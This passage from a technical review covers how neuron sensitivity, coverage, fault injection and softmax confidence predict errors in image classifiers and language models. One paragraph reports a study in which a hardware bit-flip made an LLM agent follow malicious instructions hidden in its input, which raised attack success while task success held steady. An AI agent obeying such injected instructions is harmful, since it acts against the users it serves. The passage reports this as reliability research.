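The numerator is the shortfall from a perfect ranking. The table shows the results for clean images. ImageNet-100 contains photographs in 100 classes, and DeiT is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Dataset and network | Error rate | APFD, sensitivity | APFD, softmax | AUROC, sensitivity | AUROC, softmax |
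|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-20 | 7.5% | 57.0% | 83.7% | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 19.7% | 53.4% | 77.1% | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 4.6% | 54.1% | 88.7% | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| ImageNet-100, DeiT | 11.2% | 67.4% | 86.9% | 0.70 | 0.92 |

On the first three datasets, sensitivity was only slightly better than guessing. Among the methods that ran on each dataset, it ranked 13th of 23 on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, 14th of 22 on SVHN and 11th of 19 on ImageNet-100. Every score based on output uncertainty ranked higher on all four. Sensitivity's mean rank over the 12 image collections, including the corrupted and attacked ones, was 10.7. The mean rank was 6.7 for softmax confidence and 5.8 for the gap between the top two probabilities, but those two averages also include six text collections on which sensitivity did not run.

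Sensitivity also did worse than softmax confidence on all four corrupted collections, which included noise, blur and weather effects. On CIFAR-10 its APFD was 53.5%, against 70.0% for confidence. On the attacked collections, where half the images were adversarial examples, sensitivity did better than confidence on Fashion-MNIST (59.2% against 51.6%), CIFAR-10 (54.4% against 49.6%) and SVHN (56.6% against 50.3%), but worse on ImageNet-100 (69.1% against 84.4%). An attack can move an image well past the decision boundary, so the network misclassifies it with high confidence.

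### Why the two comparisons disagree

The two studies share three combinations of dataset and architecture. For these, Huang and colleagues' fault detection rates imply a sensitivity AUROC of at least roughly 0.62 to 0.71, whereas Li and colleagues' figures imply 0.54 to 0.58. The choice of statistic cannot explain a gap this large.

Under-training may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. On CIFAR-10, sensitivity performed close to chance on Li and colleagues' ResNet-20, even though that network was less accurate on the original images (80.3%) than the deliberately under-trained ResNet-20 in the original study (86.1%).

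The source of the errors seems a more likely explanation. Many of the errors in the original experiments came from the same seven transformations that Huang and colleagues used to measure sensitivity. None of the errors on Li and colleagues' clean images came from these transformations. Their corrupted images test this explanation less directly because the corruptions only partly overlap with the seven transformations.

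Differences in implementation could also matter. Li and colleagues took most rival methods from official repositories and used the published settings, but measuring sensitivity at an early layer of a deep network can easily make it a weaker predictor. Running both kinds of test images through the same networks with the same code would separate these explanations.

Ranking methods that come first in the paper introducing them often do worse elsewhere. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Distance-Aware Test Input Selection for Deep Neural Networks* that their method, DATIS, significantly outperformed 15 others. But in the 2026 comparison, a version of DATIS without its step for removing redundant images had a mean rank of 7.9, behind softmax confidence. DuFP came first in that comparison, with a mean rank of 1.2, but it may also do worse elsewhere.

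### Why neuron coverage failed

Neuron coverage was an earlier attempt to test networks using their internal activations. It borrows from ordinary software testing, where a tester tries to execute every line of a program because tests can't reveal a bug in a line they never run. Its simplest form counts a neuron as covered once some test input pushes its activation above a threshold, such as 0.5. A finer version divides each neuron's activation range into, say, 1,000 segments and counts how many the inputs reach.

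A neuron, however, differs from a line of code because it contributes to many correct and incorrect predictions, and activating it doesn't show whether its weights are right. A network may correctly label a clear image of a common object that activates many neurons and mislabel an ambiguous image that activates few.

Coverage and sensitivity also measure different properties of a neuron. Suppose blurring an image lowers one neuron's activation from 0.90 to 0.88 and raises another's from 0.40 to 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, the original image covers only the first neuron. The response sensitivity is 0.02 for the first neuron and 0.30 for the second, so the uncovered neuron is far more sensitive. Sensitivity at least measures whether the network's processing is stable, which is plausibly connected to error.

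One of the two ways to rank images by coverage is to repeatedly pick the image that covers the most neurons not yet covered. Once a few images have covered nearly all the neurons, the rest of the order is arbitrary. Li and colleagues found that this method, with the simple threshold, had an APFD between 49.7% and 50.9% on all six clean image and text datasets, about the same as random ordering.

The other way is to rank each image by its own number of covered neurons. The APFD was 67.0% on clean SVHN images but 31.9% on Fashion-MNIST. Reversing the Fashion-MNIST ranking would give an APFD of 68.1%, so the count contained information about errors there, and more than sensitivity did. But a higher count went with more errors on one dataset and fewer on the other, and a tester can't tell which applies without labels. On attacked SVHN images, ranking by this count had the highest APFD of any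 method, 69.4%.

An older replication supports the general finding. In *Simple techniques work surprisingly well for neural network test prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) trained 32,200 models and confirmed that DeepGini outperformed neuron coverage and surprise coverage. They also found that equally simple or simpler uncertainty scores did about as well.

Converting a useful score into coverage can make it much less useful. Liu and colleagues ranked images by distance-based surprise and got 0.943 for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, almost the same as the 0.942 for softmax confidence. Li and colleagues first converted surprise into coverage, and their distance-based version had an APFD of about 50% on every clean image dataset. Surprise adequacy's poor results in some comparisons may therefore be due more to the conversion than to the activations.

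### Does perturbation add anything to confidence?

A score that predicts errors less well than softmax confidence can still improve predictions when combined with it. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether this holds for the stability of a network's outputs. They applied six mild changes to each image, including rotation, blur and noise, and recorded how often the predicted class stayed the same and how much the confidence moved.

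They prove that a change can alter the predicted class only if the margin is at most √2 times the distance the logits move. For example, if an image has a margin of 2, its label can't change when its logits move by a distance of 1, because √2 is less than 2, but it may change when they move by 3. The margin is already available from the original output, so the second run helps detect errors only if the logits of misclassified images move differently from those of correctly classified images with similar original outputs.

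On clean images with similar margins, the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely above chance. Across 201 evaluations, the combined consistency score was on average worse than softmax confidence in every family of models. For convolutional networks whose feature extractors were left unchanged, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. The stability of the predicted class was also nearly useless for predicting errors among high-confidence predictions, where Huang and colleagues expect internal sensitivity to help most.

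This is strong evidence against measuring sensitivity at the output of a network on clean data, but weaker evidence against measuring it in hidden neurons, whose activations contain information that the logits don't. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report how well neuron sensitivity separates errors from correct answers among predictions with the same confidence. Testing this would be the most useful next experiment.

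Softmax confidence also beat EffiMAP, the perturbation method that Liu and colleagues tested, in all ten of their clean image settings. The largest gap was on MNIST with LeNet-5, where confidence scored 0.985 and EffiMAP 0.753. On attacked images they were almost level, with averages of 0.895 and 0.898.

Kalita and Singh also found that perturbation helps when noise or an attack has made the confidence score misleading. Consistency detected errors better than the margin did on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, but not on images with kinds of change that they had not used for fitting. On attacks that changed each pixel by at most 2/255, consistency distinguished attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. A value below 0.5 means that the network was usually more confident about the attacked images than the clean ones. An attacker who knows about the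 consistency check can evade it, but then succeeds much less often in changing the prediction.

### Other uses of internal activations

Internal activations can help detect errors without any perturbation, but the results depend on how the score uses them. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) measured how far each CIFAR-10 image's activations were from the average for its predicted class, using a ResNet-18 with 92.9% accuracy. Softmax confidence detected the network's errors with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for the distance score. Adding entropy and the distance score to confidence lowered its AUROC to 0.881.

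The same experiment measured how many predictions the system could accept while guaranteeing, with 95% statistical confidence, an error rate of at most 5% among them. With 1,000 labelled images for setting the threshold, entropy accepted 84.8% of the test images and the combination accepted 80.6%. The actual error rate among the accepted images was about 2% for both. With 250 labelled images, neither distance nor the combination could meet the guarantee. Gogulapati trained only one network, so the exact differences may not hold elsewhere.

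*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) explains why such distances often add little information beyond confidence. Training makes the last hidden layer separate the classes, and the distance to a class mostly measures that separation, which confidence already reflects. Measuring distance relative to the predicted class instead of all the training data raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points for distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points for distance combined with confidence.

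Their method, CANARY, removes the 512 directions in which the activations vary most. It then measures an image's distance, in the remaining directions, to the 100th-nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class, and combines this distance with softmax confidence. They tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using five networks and many sets of altered or naturally different images. They compared rankings using the risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate among accepted predictions against the share accepted. CANARY matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of 385 cases, as measured by the area between this curve and that of a perfect ranking.

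The improvement is reliable but can be very small. AUROC rose by 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points for two versions of the same transformer, and the gain was larger for the version whose confidence predicted error less well. The largest gains were on naturally different photographs, where a tester is most likely to need help.

DuFP also uses distances in the last hidden layer, but compares how densely the training images of different classes surround the new image. It beat softmax confidence in all 18 of Li and colleagues' image and text settings. On the four clean image datasets, its APFD converts to AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93, about 0.01 to 0.04 higher than those of softmax confidence.

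*From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) reports results for object detection, where a network must locate objects as well as name them. Adding internal features to an error estimator that already used the detector's outputs improved its ranking of errors in 15 of 16 conditions, but made its estimated probabilities of error more accurate in only four, as measured by the average squared difference from the outcomes. Internal features can therefore help a tester choose images to label without giving a better estimate of how many the detector gets wrong.

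Some of the positive results are unreliable. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.79 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for competing methods. The mean comes from three training runs that scored 0.96, 0.91 and 0.50, so one run did no better than chance. The competing methods' scores are also suspiciously low, given that plain softmax confidence reached 0.923 on the same dataset in Gogulapati's experiment.

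A tester can also improve on confidence without looking at individual neurons. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that dividing all the logits by a constant made confidence values more accurate but did not bring the ranking closer to perfect. Averaging several separately trained networks improved both. Liu and colleagues compared predictions from up to 30 saved stages of one network's training, and combined their variability with the gap between the top two probabilities. The combined score beat softmax confidence in 13 of 14 settings, but the developer must have kept those earlier stages.

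## Predicting which neurons cause errors when disturbed

The most direct way to find neurons that can cause errors is to corrupt them one at a time and count the resulting misclassifications. Thousands of corruptions per neuron take a long time, so engineers who study hardware faults also look for faster sensitivity measures that predict the result. Some of these measures work fairly well, but they predict how much a neuron influences the output, and the most influential neurons are often the ones the network depends on most.

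### Injecting faults into feature maps

Mahmoud and colleagues tested 11 trained image classifiers, seven on ImageNet and four on the smaller CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets. Each fault changed one 8-bit value in a feature map, either by flipping one of its bits or by replacing it with a random value from the map's usual range. They left out every image that the undisturbed network misclassified, so the fault caused every misclassification they counted.

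A map's vulnerability is its mismatch rate (the share of corruptions that cause a misclassification) multiplied by the probability that a fault hits it, which was estimated from the map's share of the network's multiplications. Suppose one map performs 2% of the multiplications and has a mismatch rate of 1%, while another performs 0.5% and has a rate of 3%. Their vulnerabilities are 0.02% and 0.015%, so the first map adds more to the network's total vulnerability, even though a fault in it is less likely to cause a misclassification.

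On average, less than a third of the feature maps accounted for 76% of the vulnerability. In SqueezeNet, computing the most vulnerable maps twice would catch 90% of the harmful faults with less than 30% extra computation. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) reports similarly uneven sensitivity across the layers of five convolutional networks. But its heat maps can exaggerate the differences, because each colour scale runs from the network's least sensitive layer to its most sensitive one, even when the two are close.

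Mahmoud and colleagues also concluded that a map's share of the total hardly depends on the type of fault. For ResNet-50, the average difference between random replacement and a bit flip was only 0.7 per 100,000. If this figure compares individual maps' shares, it supports their conclusion less than it seems to, because ResNet-50 has 26,560 maps. The average share is therefore 3.8 per 100,000, and the difference is 19% of that. By the same calculation, the difference is 3% of the average share for AlexNet and 31% for SqueezeNet.

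### Counting changes in the loss

Most corruptions don't change the predicted class, so estimating the mismatch rate takes a very large number of them. If one map has a mismatch rate of 1% and another has a rate of 2%, 256 corruptions of each produce about three and five mismatches on average, so chance can easily reverse their order. With 12,288 corruptions per map, the largest number in these experiments, the expected counts are about 123 and 246.

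Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also measured the average absolute change in the loss. If a fault lowers the probability of the correct class from 90% to 60%, the loss rises by 0.41. This change is included in the average even though the predicted label stays the same and the fault doesn't count toward the mismatch rate.

To compare two rankings, they added up the maps' vulnerability in each ranking's order and averaged the gap between the two running totals. For ResNet-50, the loss measure after 256 corruptions per map was within 0.2 percentage points of its value after 2,048. On held-out images, the average gap was 0.4 points for rankings by loss and 0.6 points for rankings by mismatch.

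The measure uses absolute changes, so a fault that raises the correct class's probability from 60% to 90% counts as much as one that lowers it from 90% to 60%. The measure agrees with the mismatch rate because neurons that can change the output a lot in one direction can usually do so in the other.

### Predicting vulnerability without injecting faults

The same study tested six measures that need no injected faults. Three used only the activations: a map's largest value, its range and its average overall size. A fourth used the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each neuron on the loss. The other two were versions of "noise gain", which is based on the margin.

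The gradient did best, with an average gap of 6.7 points. If 30% of the maps account for 76% of the vulnerability, a random order would have an average gap of at least 23 points. The gradient therefore recovers most of the ranking, but it is far less accurate than injecting faults.

Noise gain is closely related to tolerance. For a feature map *F* and a predicted class *c*, it is the average over images of

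$$\sum_{i\neq c}\ \sum_{a\in F}\frac{\left(\partial(z_i-z_c)/\partial a\right)^2}{(z_i-z_c)^2}$$

For a neuron that feeds the logits directly, each term is one divided by the square of the change in activation needed for class *i* to overtake class *c*. This measure surprisingly did worse than the gradient, even though it takes the margin into account. Averaging may be the reason, because a few images near the decision boundary can determine the result. An image on which the neuron's tolerance is 0.01 contributes 10,000, while an image on which it is 1 contributes 1.

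The gradient is faster to compute, but how much faster depends on the network. For ResNet-50, 2,048 corruptions per map took 35.5 hours and the gradient took 2.5. Since running time is proportional to the number of corruptions, 256 per map would take about 4.4 hours, a small increase over the gradient for a much better ranking. For GoogleNet, 256 per map would take about an hour, compared with five minutes for the gradient.

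Two years earlier, Schorn, Guntoro and Ascheid (2018) had proposed another predictor in *Accurate Neuron Resilience Prediction for a Flexible Reliability Management*. They simulated hardware faults in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, protected the neurons their method rated least resilient, and reported significantly better accuracy than existing methods. The method uses layer-wise relevance propagation, as Schorn, Elsken and colleagues (2019) explained in *Automated design of error-resilient and hardware-efficient deep neural networks*. It starts with a total relevance of 1 at the correct class and passes it backwards, dividing it among the neurons of each layer according to how much each contributed.

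Relevance and gradients can rank neurons very differently, and which one predicts errors better depends on the fault. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 5 and an outgoing weight of 0.2, and another has an activation of 0.1 and a weight of 2. Their contributions to the logit are 1 and 0.2, so a fault that sets the activation to zero does more damage in the first neuron. The gradient is ten times as large for the second neuron, so a fault that adds 10 to the activation changes the logit by 20 for that neuron and by 2 for the first.

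Schorn and colleagues found that relevance outperformed gradients. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test relevance, but one of their versions of noise gain also multiplies each derivative by the activation, and it did no better than the plain gradient. So it is unclear how far the advantage of relevance extends beyond the networks and faults that Schorn and colleagues simulated.

The relevances of the neurons in each layer add up to 1, so the average is 1/64 in a layer of 64 neurons and 1/4,096 in a layer of 4,096. Schorn and colleagues used this to estimate a network's resilience from its architecture alone, with adjustments for layers that pool or add activations. The estimates correlated strongly with the results of injecting faults. Because the estimates use neither trained weights nor images, they can't predict which images the trained network will misclassify.

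### When a changed label is not an error

Schorn and colleagues define sensitivity to faults as the probability that the predicted class changes, whether or not the original prediction was right. The layer-by-layer experiments in *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* (2020) also compare each result with the network's own fault-free prediction. This makes sense for an engineer who wants the chip to compute what the network would have computed without faults, but a fault that changes a wrong prediction may correct it.

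Suppose a two-class network misclassifies 20% of images, and a fault changes 10% of its predictions, affecting right and wrong ones at the same rate. The fault makes 8% of all predictions wrong and corrects 2%, so the error rate rises by 6 percentage points, not 10. If half the changed predictions were already wrong, the error rate doesn't rise. Faults could plausibly change wrong predictions at a higher rate than right ones, because predictions with small margins are both easier to change and more often wrong.

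Mahmoud and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only images that the network classifies correctly. For SqueezeNet, this excludes about 42% of ImageNet test images.

Some recent results on language models show the same effect. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single bits in three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters as the models worked on 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, corrupting an activation just before the first word of the answer lowered average accuracy from 83.7% to 79.5%. On XCOPA, a two-choice reasoning test in less widely spoken languages, it lowered accuracy from 55.7% to 54.4%.

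The models may not have been more resistant to faults on XCOPA than on BoolQ. If faults change right and wrong answers equally often, and always to the other valid answer, the fall in accuracy on BoolQ implies that about 6.3% of answers changed. If the same share changed on XCOPA, accuracy would fall by only 0.7 points, because nearly half of the changes would correct wrong answers. Huang, Di and Li conclude that fault experiments are informative only on tasks that the model performs well.

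### Hardware faults in larger models

The location of a fault matters in language models too. These models are stacks of similar blocks, each of which updates a running representation of the text. In the same experiments, faults in the last three or four blocks did more damage than faults in earlier blocks. On a set of science questions, Phi-3.5-mini scored between 81.3% and 82.2% with a fault in any of its first 29 blocks and about 80.3% with a fault in one of the last three. Huang, Di and Li attribute the difference to later blocks partly correcting errors from earlier ones.

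The differences within the last block were larger. The most fragile part was the down-projection, which compresses a wide layer of neurons back to the width of the running representation. Faults there lowered accuracy on BoolQ by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three models. Faults in the step that expands the representation did the least damage. The researchers suggest that expansion spreads an error over many numbers, while compression concentrates it.

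In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped many weight bits at once at chosen error rates. At low rates, most of the corrupted answers were fluent but contained faulty reasoning. At high rates, they became strings of meaningless tokens. On programming tasks, the change was abrupt, and every corrupted answer was meaningless above a rate of one flipped bit in a billion.

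They also found that attention and feed-forward layers were more fragile than the table that turns words into numbers. Part of this difference may be due to size, because larger parts of a model receive more flips at the same error rate. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so a rate of one in a billion flips about 112 of them. Feed-forward layers contain more than 60% of the parameters in most of these models. A flip in the word table also has no effect unless the text contains the affected word. Testing each part at the same error rate therefore doesn't give a fair comparison of how sensitive individual weights are.

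A corrupted output may also have no effect on the final result. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits of a single weight in agents, which are language models that use tools over several steps, and left the fault in place throughout the task. When the fault led to a malformed tool call, agents still completed between 3.3% and 25.9% of tasks, depending on the model. Some noticed that the intended change had not happened and tried again. Agents that repeated a single token until they reached the output limit never recovered.

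Other faults did harm without lowering the agent's success rate on its assigned tasks, which is the usual measure. Rubey and colleagues picked one fault that had made an agent follow malicious instructions hidden in its input, and replayed it on the whole benchmark. The agent's success rate was 58% with the fault and 56% without it, but the success rate of attacks rose from 31% to 43%. They chose this fault because it had already caused a failure, so the result shows that such faults exist but doesn't show that they are common.

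### Sensitive neurons and the wrong class

Adversarial examples provide another test, in which the disturbance comes from the image and reaches every neuron. Zhang and colleagues attacked a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10 so that it predicted a chosen wrong class. They calculated the contribution of each neuron in the last hidden layer to that class by multiplying its activation on the attacked image by its weight to the class's logit. They then compared how the neurons ranked by contribution and by response sensitivity.

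The Spearman correlation averaged 0.428 and ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 across the ten classes. With ResNet-18 and 200 ImageNet classes, it was above 0.35 for more than 85% of the classes. The relationship is real but moderate, since a correlation of 0.428 means one ranking accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other.

We should expect some correlation because of how the attack works. To raise the chosen class's logit, the attack tends to increase the activations of neurons with positive weights to that class. These neurons have a high sensitivity because their activations have changed, and a high contribution because their activations are now large. Zhang and colleagues don't report how sensitivity correlates with contributions to the correct class on clean images. Without that result, we can't tell whether sensitive neurons contribute especially to wrong predictions or to predictions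 in general.

The measure of contribution also leaves out drops in the correct class's logit. If a neuron that supports the correct class with a weight of 1 falls from 3 to 0, that class's logit falls by 3. The neuron is highly sensitive and helped cause the error, but its contribution to the wrong class is zero. This may be one reason the correlation isn't higher.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the 20 most sensitive neurons with the 20 that contributed most, using a similarity score based on the number of edits needed to turn one list into the other. The average score was 0.554, but under their formula two lists with no neurons in common, which need 20 substitutions, still score 0.5. Some classes scored 0.46, below the formula's minimum, so the calculation probably differed from the published description, and the rank correlation is the more reliable evidence.

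Which neurons are most sensitive also depends on the attack. When Zhang and colleagues changed the target class, the most sensitive neurons stayed much the same in early layers but varied a lot in late ones. The most sensitive late-layer neurons for one kind of error may therefore be poor predictors of another.

### Attacks aimed at one neuron

Suri and Evans calculated the output the network would give if one neuron in the last hidden layer changed by exactly its tolerance. They then searched for a slightly altered image that produced a similar output. If low tolerance makes a neuron easier to exploit, attacks aimed at low-tolerance neurons should succeed more often.

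In two adversarially trained VGG-19 networks, attacks aimed at more tolerant neurons succeeded less often. This held up to about the 400th of 512 neurons, ranked from least to most tolerant, after which the success rate followed no clear pattern. The remaining neurons barely vary between images. Attacks aimed at them can still succeed because the search is designed to match the network's output, not the neuron's activation, and the altered image may produce that output by changing other neurons' activations.

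That also limits what the successful attacks show about the low-tolerance neurons. An attack aimed at one neuron can change others too, and Suri and Evans don't report how much of the change in output came from the targeted neuron.

On an ordinary VGG-19, attacks aimed at the single most sensitive neuron succeeded on 34.1% of images. When the attacker targeted each of the 16 most sensitive neurons in turn and counted an image as a success if any attempt worked, the rate was 99.9%, the same as for a standard attack on the whole network. Repeated attempts could explain the increase, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the network depends heavily on these 16 neurons. If each attempt had an independent 34.1% chance of success, at least one of 16 would succeed on 99.9% of images.

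### Excitable neurons

Jin and colleagues make the strongest claim about neurons and errors. They argue that "excitable" neurons, those with a large Shapley share of the change in loss, are closely related to incorrect behaviour. They first compare 500 images of the digit 9 with altered versions that were difficult for LeNet-5, and find that the altered images activated many more excitable neurons.

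The definition nearly guarantees this result. An unaltered image has no change in loss to divide among the neurons, so it has no excitable neurons. An altered image that the network misclassifies usually has a much higher loss, and the neurons' shares must add up to the increase. The comparison therefore mostly confirms that the loss is higher when the network is wrong.

Their main experiment is more informative. They altered images to make as many neurons excitable as possible, and compared the number of resulting errors with those from three methods based on neuron coverage. Each method started with 1,000 correctly classified images and altered them over 20 rounds. On LeNet-5, making neurons excitable produced 18,349 errors, compared with 18,323 for the best coverage method. Across seven image classifiers, it produced between 0.1% and 3.7% more errors than the best coverage method. It had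 a larger advantage in the variety of errors. On LeNet-5, the altered versions of each image fell into 2.9 different wrong classes on average, compared with 2.5 for the best coverage method.

Jin and colleagues report a much larger lead on networks trained with polluted data. They stamped small patches on some training images and relabelled those images as a single class. With 10% of the images polluted, their method found 757 errors in LeNet-5 from 1,000 generated images, compared with 204 for the best competing method. These counts probably cover only a particular kind of error, because one competing method caused 894 errors per 1,000 images on the well-trained LeNet-5 but 74 on the polluted one.

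These comparisons don't isolate the neurons' contribution, because the method uses the correct label and searches for changes that increase the loss, whereas the coverage methods mainly try to activate new neurons. A fairer baseline would increase the loss directly, without calculating any neuron's share. If it found as many errors, calculating the shares would only add running time. Jin and colleagues list distinguishing naturally misclassified inputs as future work, so their results don't apply to errors a network makes without any perturbation.

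### Removing the sensitive neurons

Suri and Evans found that removing sensitive neurons made the network worse. When they removed the 20% of last-layer neurons with the lowest average tolerance, accuracy fell by 9 percentage points and robustness to attacks fell by 3 points. Removing nearly half the neurons, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference to either. They had begun the study hoping that removing sensitive neurons would improve the network, as it should if those neurons were defective.

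This result is unsurprising given the tolerance formula. For a given margin, a neuron has a low tolerance when its weights to the competing classes differ greatly, so the procedure removes the neurons with the most power to separate classes. The least sensitive half includes the hundred or so neurons that barely vary, and removing one of these only shifts the logits by a nearly fixed amount.

Zhang and colleagues weakened neurons instead of removing them, multiplying the outputs of the most sensitive 10% in VGG-16 by a number below 1. As they lowered this multiplier, accuracy on clean images fell quickly and had collapsed by about 0.7. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen, less sensitive neurons had little effect. They concluded that sensitive neurons carry much of the information the network uses to recognise objects.

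The comparison probably overstates the difference, because response sensitivity tends to be higher for neurons with large activations, and these change more when multiplied by 0.7. An activation of 10 drops by 3, but an activation of 1 drops by only 0.3. A control group with similar activation sizes would show how much of the damage is due to sensitivity itself.

The most extreme result comes from language models. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the numerical representation of a short text and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then set the top-ranked neuron to zero, then the top two, and so on, until the model's perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

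In 21 models, this took between 3 and 45 neurons. Removing three from Qwen2.5-72B, which has over a billion neurons by their count, raised perplexity from 10 to about 22,000 and reduced accuracy to zero on all seven benchmarks they tried. (They also describe a perplexity rise of 20 orders of magnitude in this model, but their results list that figure for the much smaller Gemma-7B.) Removing up to 1,000 neurons chosen by gradient or activation size did far less damage.

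The critical neurons mattered mainly as a group. Removing any one of the four in Llama-3.2-1B raised its perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and removing any three raised it to at most 24.9, but removing all four raised it to 1.6 million. A test that disturbs neurons one at a time, as most fault-injection experiments do, would not have shown that these neurons were critical.

Most of these neurons are outputs of the down-projection, the part of the block that Huang, Di and Li found most fragile. Qin and colleagues argue that they aren't merely neurons with unusually large values, because the results were the same at three levels of numerical precision. That rules out rounding errors, but a neuron can have unusually large values at any precision. The failure of the ranking by activation size is better evidence for their view. However, the noise was strong, and in one model the list became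 stable only when the noise scale reached 5, so the ranking may not reflect the response to small disturbances.

In all three studies, the networks did worse without their most sensitive neurons, so as a group these neurons were useful, not defective.

A useful neuron can still cause particular mistakes. Suri and Evans give the example of a classifier that relies heavily on tyres to recognise vehicles, so an aeroplane's tyres can cause it to misclassify the image. Suppose a tyre-detecting neuron is essential for recognising 300 cars in a test set and causes the network to mistake 20 aeroplanes for cars. Removing it would correct 20 errors and create 300. A tester can't use the neuron's high sensitivity to separate the two groups of images, because the neuron responds to tyres in both.

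Zhang and colleagues found one case in which weakening sensitive neurons helped. With a multiplier of 0.95, the network was more accurate on attacked images than when they weakened the less sensitive neurons by the same amount, and about as accurate on clean images. The advantage reversed as they lowered the multiplier further.

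## Comparing whole models by their sensitivity

Among networks trained on the same images until they classify all of them correctly, the less sensitive ones tend to make fewer errors on new images. This tendency can disappear or reverse when the networks are trained differently. For example, adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training images, makes a network much less sensitive but also less accurate on ordinary images.

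### Networks with perfect training accuracy

Novak and colleagues provide the best evidence for the link. They trained fully connected networks, in which each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer, and varied the width, depth, activation function, initial weights, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. On CIFAR-10, 2,160 of these networks classified every training image correctly. Those with a lower average Jacobian norm on the test images had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, and therefore a lower test error. The same relationship appeared on the other three image datasets.

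Equal training accuracy matters because a network that has learned very little can also be insensitive. For example, a network that gives the same probabilities for every image has a Jacobian norm of zero, but its error rate is 90% if there are ten equally common classes.

Novak and colleagues also trained pairs of networks that differed in only one respect. The table shows which network in each pair had the lower Jacobian norm and the smaller gap.

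| What differed | Less sensitive, smaller gap | More sensitive, larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Correct | Random |
| Training images | With shifted copies | Without shifted copies |
| Activation function | ReLU | HardSigmoid (a sigmoid made of straight lines) |
| Images per training step | A small batch | The whole training set |

Both networks in every pair had perfect training accuracy, except in the comparison of shifted copies. The most extreme case is the network trained on random labels, which has to memorise the training images and can do no better than chance on new ones. The Jacobian norm distinguishes it from the network that learned real classes, without using any test labels. But these comparisons don't prove that lowering sensitivity reduces errors, because each change also affects the network in other ways.

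A second measure, based on individual neurons, did less well. Novak and colleagues shifted an image horizontally through 28 positions and counted how many times ReLU neurons switched between zero and positive outputs. This count agreed with the gap in three of the four paired comparisons, all but the one about batch size. It did not generally track the gap across networks of different sizes, because larger networks have more neurons that can switch. The neuron sensitivity score of Huang and colleagues is also a sum over neurons, so it would have the same problem.

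### Output sensitivity and the test loss

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, extended the comparison to convolutional networks. They added random noise ε to the pixels and measured the change in the logits. With *K* classes, their output sensitivity is

$$S=\operatorname{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(z_k(x+\varepsilon)-z_k(x)\bigr)\right]$$

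Forouzesh and colleagues average the changes over the classes, then take the variance over images and noise to get the sensitivity, *S*. Across versions of AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and a smaller convolutional network, the logarithms of *S* and the test loss had a correlation of 0.97. In a later version of the paper, they also report correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 for narrower comparisons, such as networks of different depths or with and without dropout.

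Their explanation uses the standard division of error into bias and variance. If we train the same architecture many times from different random starting weights, its predictions for an image will differ between runs. The variance measures these differences, and the bias measures how far the average prediction is from the truth. Under strong assumptions about the weights, the variance is proportional to *S*. Neglecting the bias then gives

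$$L\approx\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{2K}\cdot\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,S}$$

where *L* is the test loss, σ_x² is the average squared pixel value and σ_ε² is the variance of the noise. According to this formula, quadrupling *S* doubles the loss. Forouzesh and colleagues justify neglecting the bias by the near-zero training loss, but a network can fit its training images perfectly and still be wrong on average about new ones.

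The correlation of 0.97 is also weaker evidence about error rates than it looks, because both the loss and *S* depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by ten doesn't change any predictions, but if the logits are already large, it raises the loss about tenfold and *S* a hundredfold, which moves the network along the line the formula predicts. A set of networks with identical error rates but different logit scales could therefore produce a nearly perfect correlation.

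This probably explains much of the result. On CIFAR-10, guessing all ten classes with equal probability gives a loss of 2.3, whose logarithm is 0.8. The plot of the main result extends to a logarithm of about 20. A logarithm of 10 already means a loss of 22,000, which requires the logits of wrong classes to exceed the correct class's logit by thousands. Several of the networks started from unusually large random weights, which would produce logits of this size. In a separate comparison of two VGGs and two ResNets with test accuracies of up to 87%, the correlation between *S* and the loss was only 0.65.

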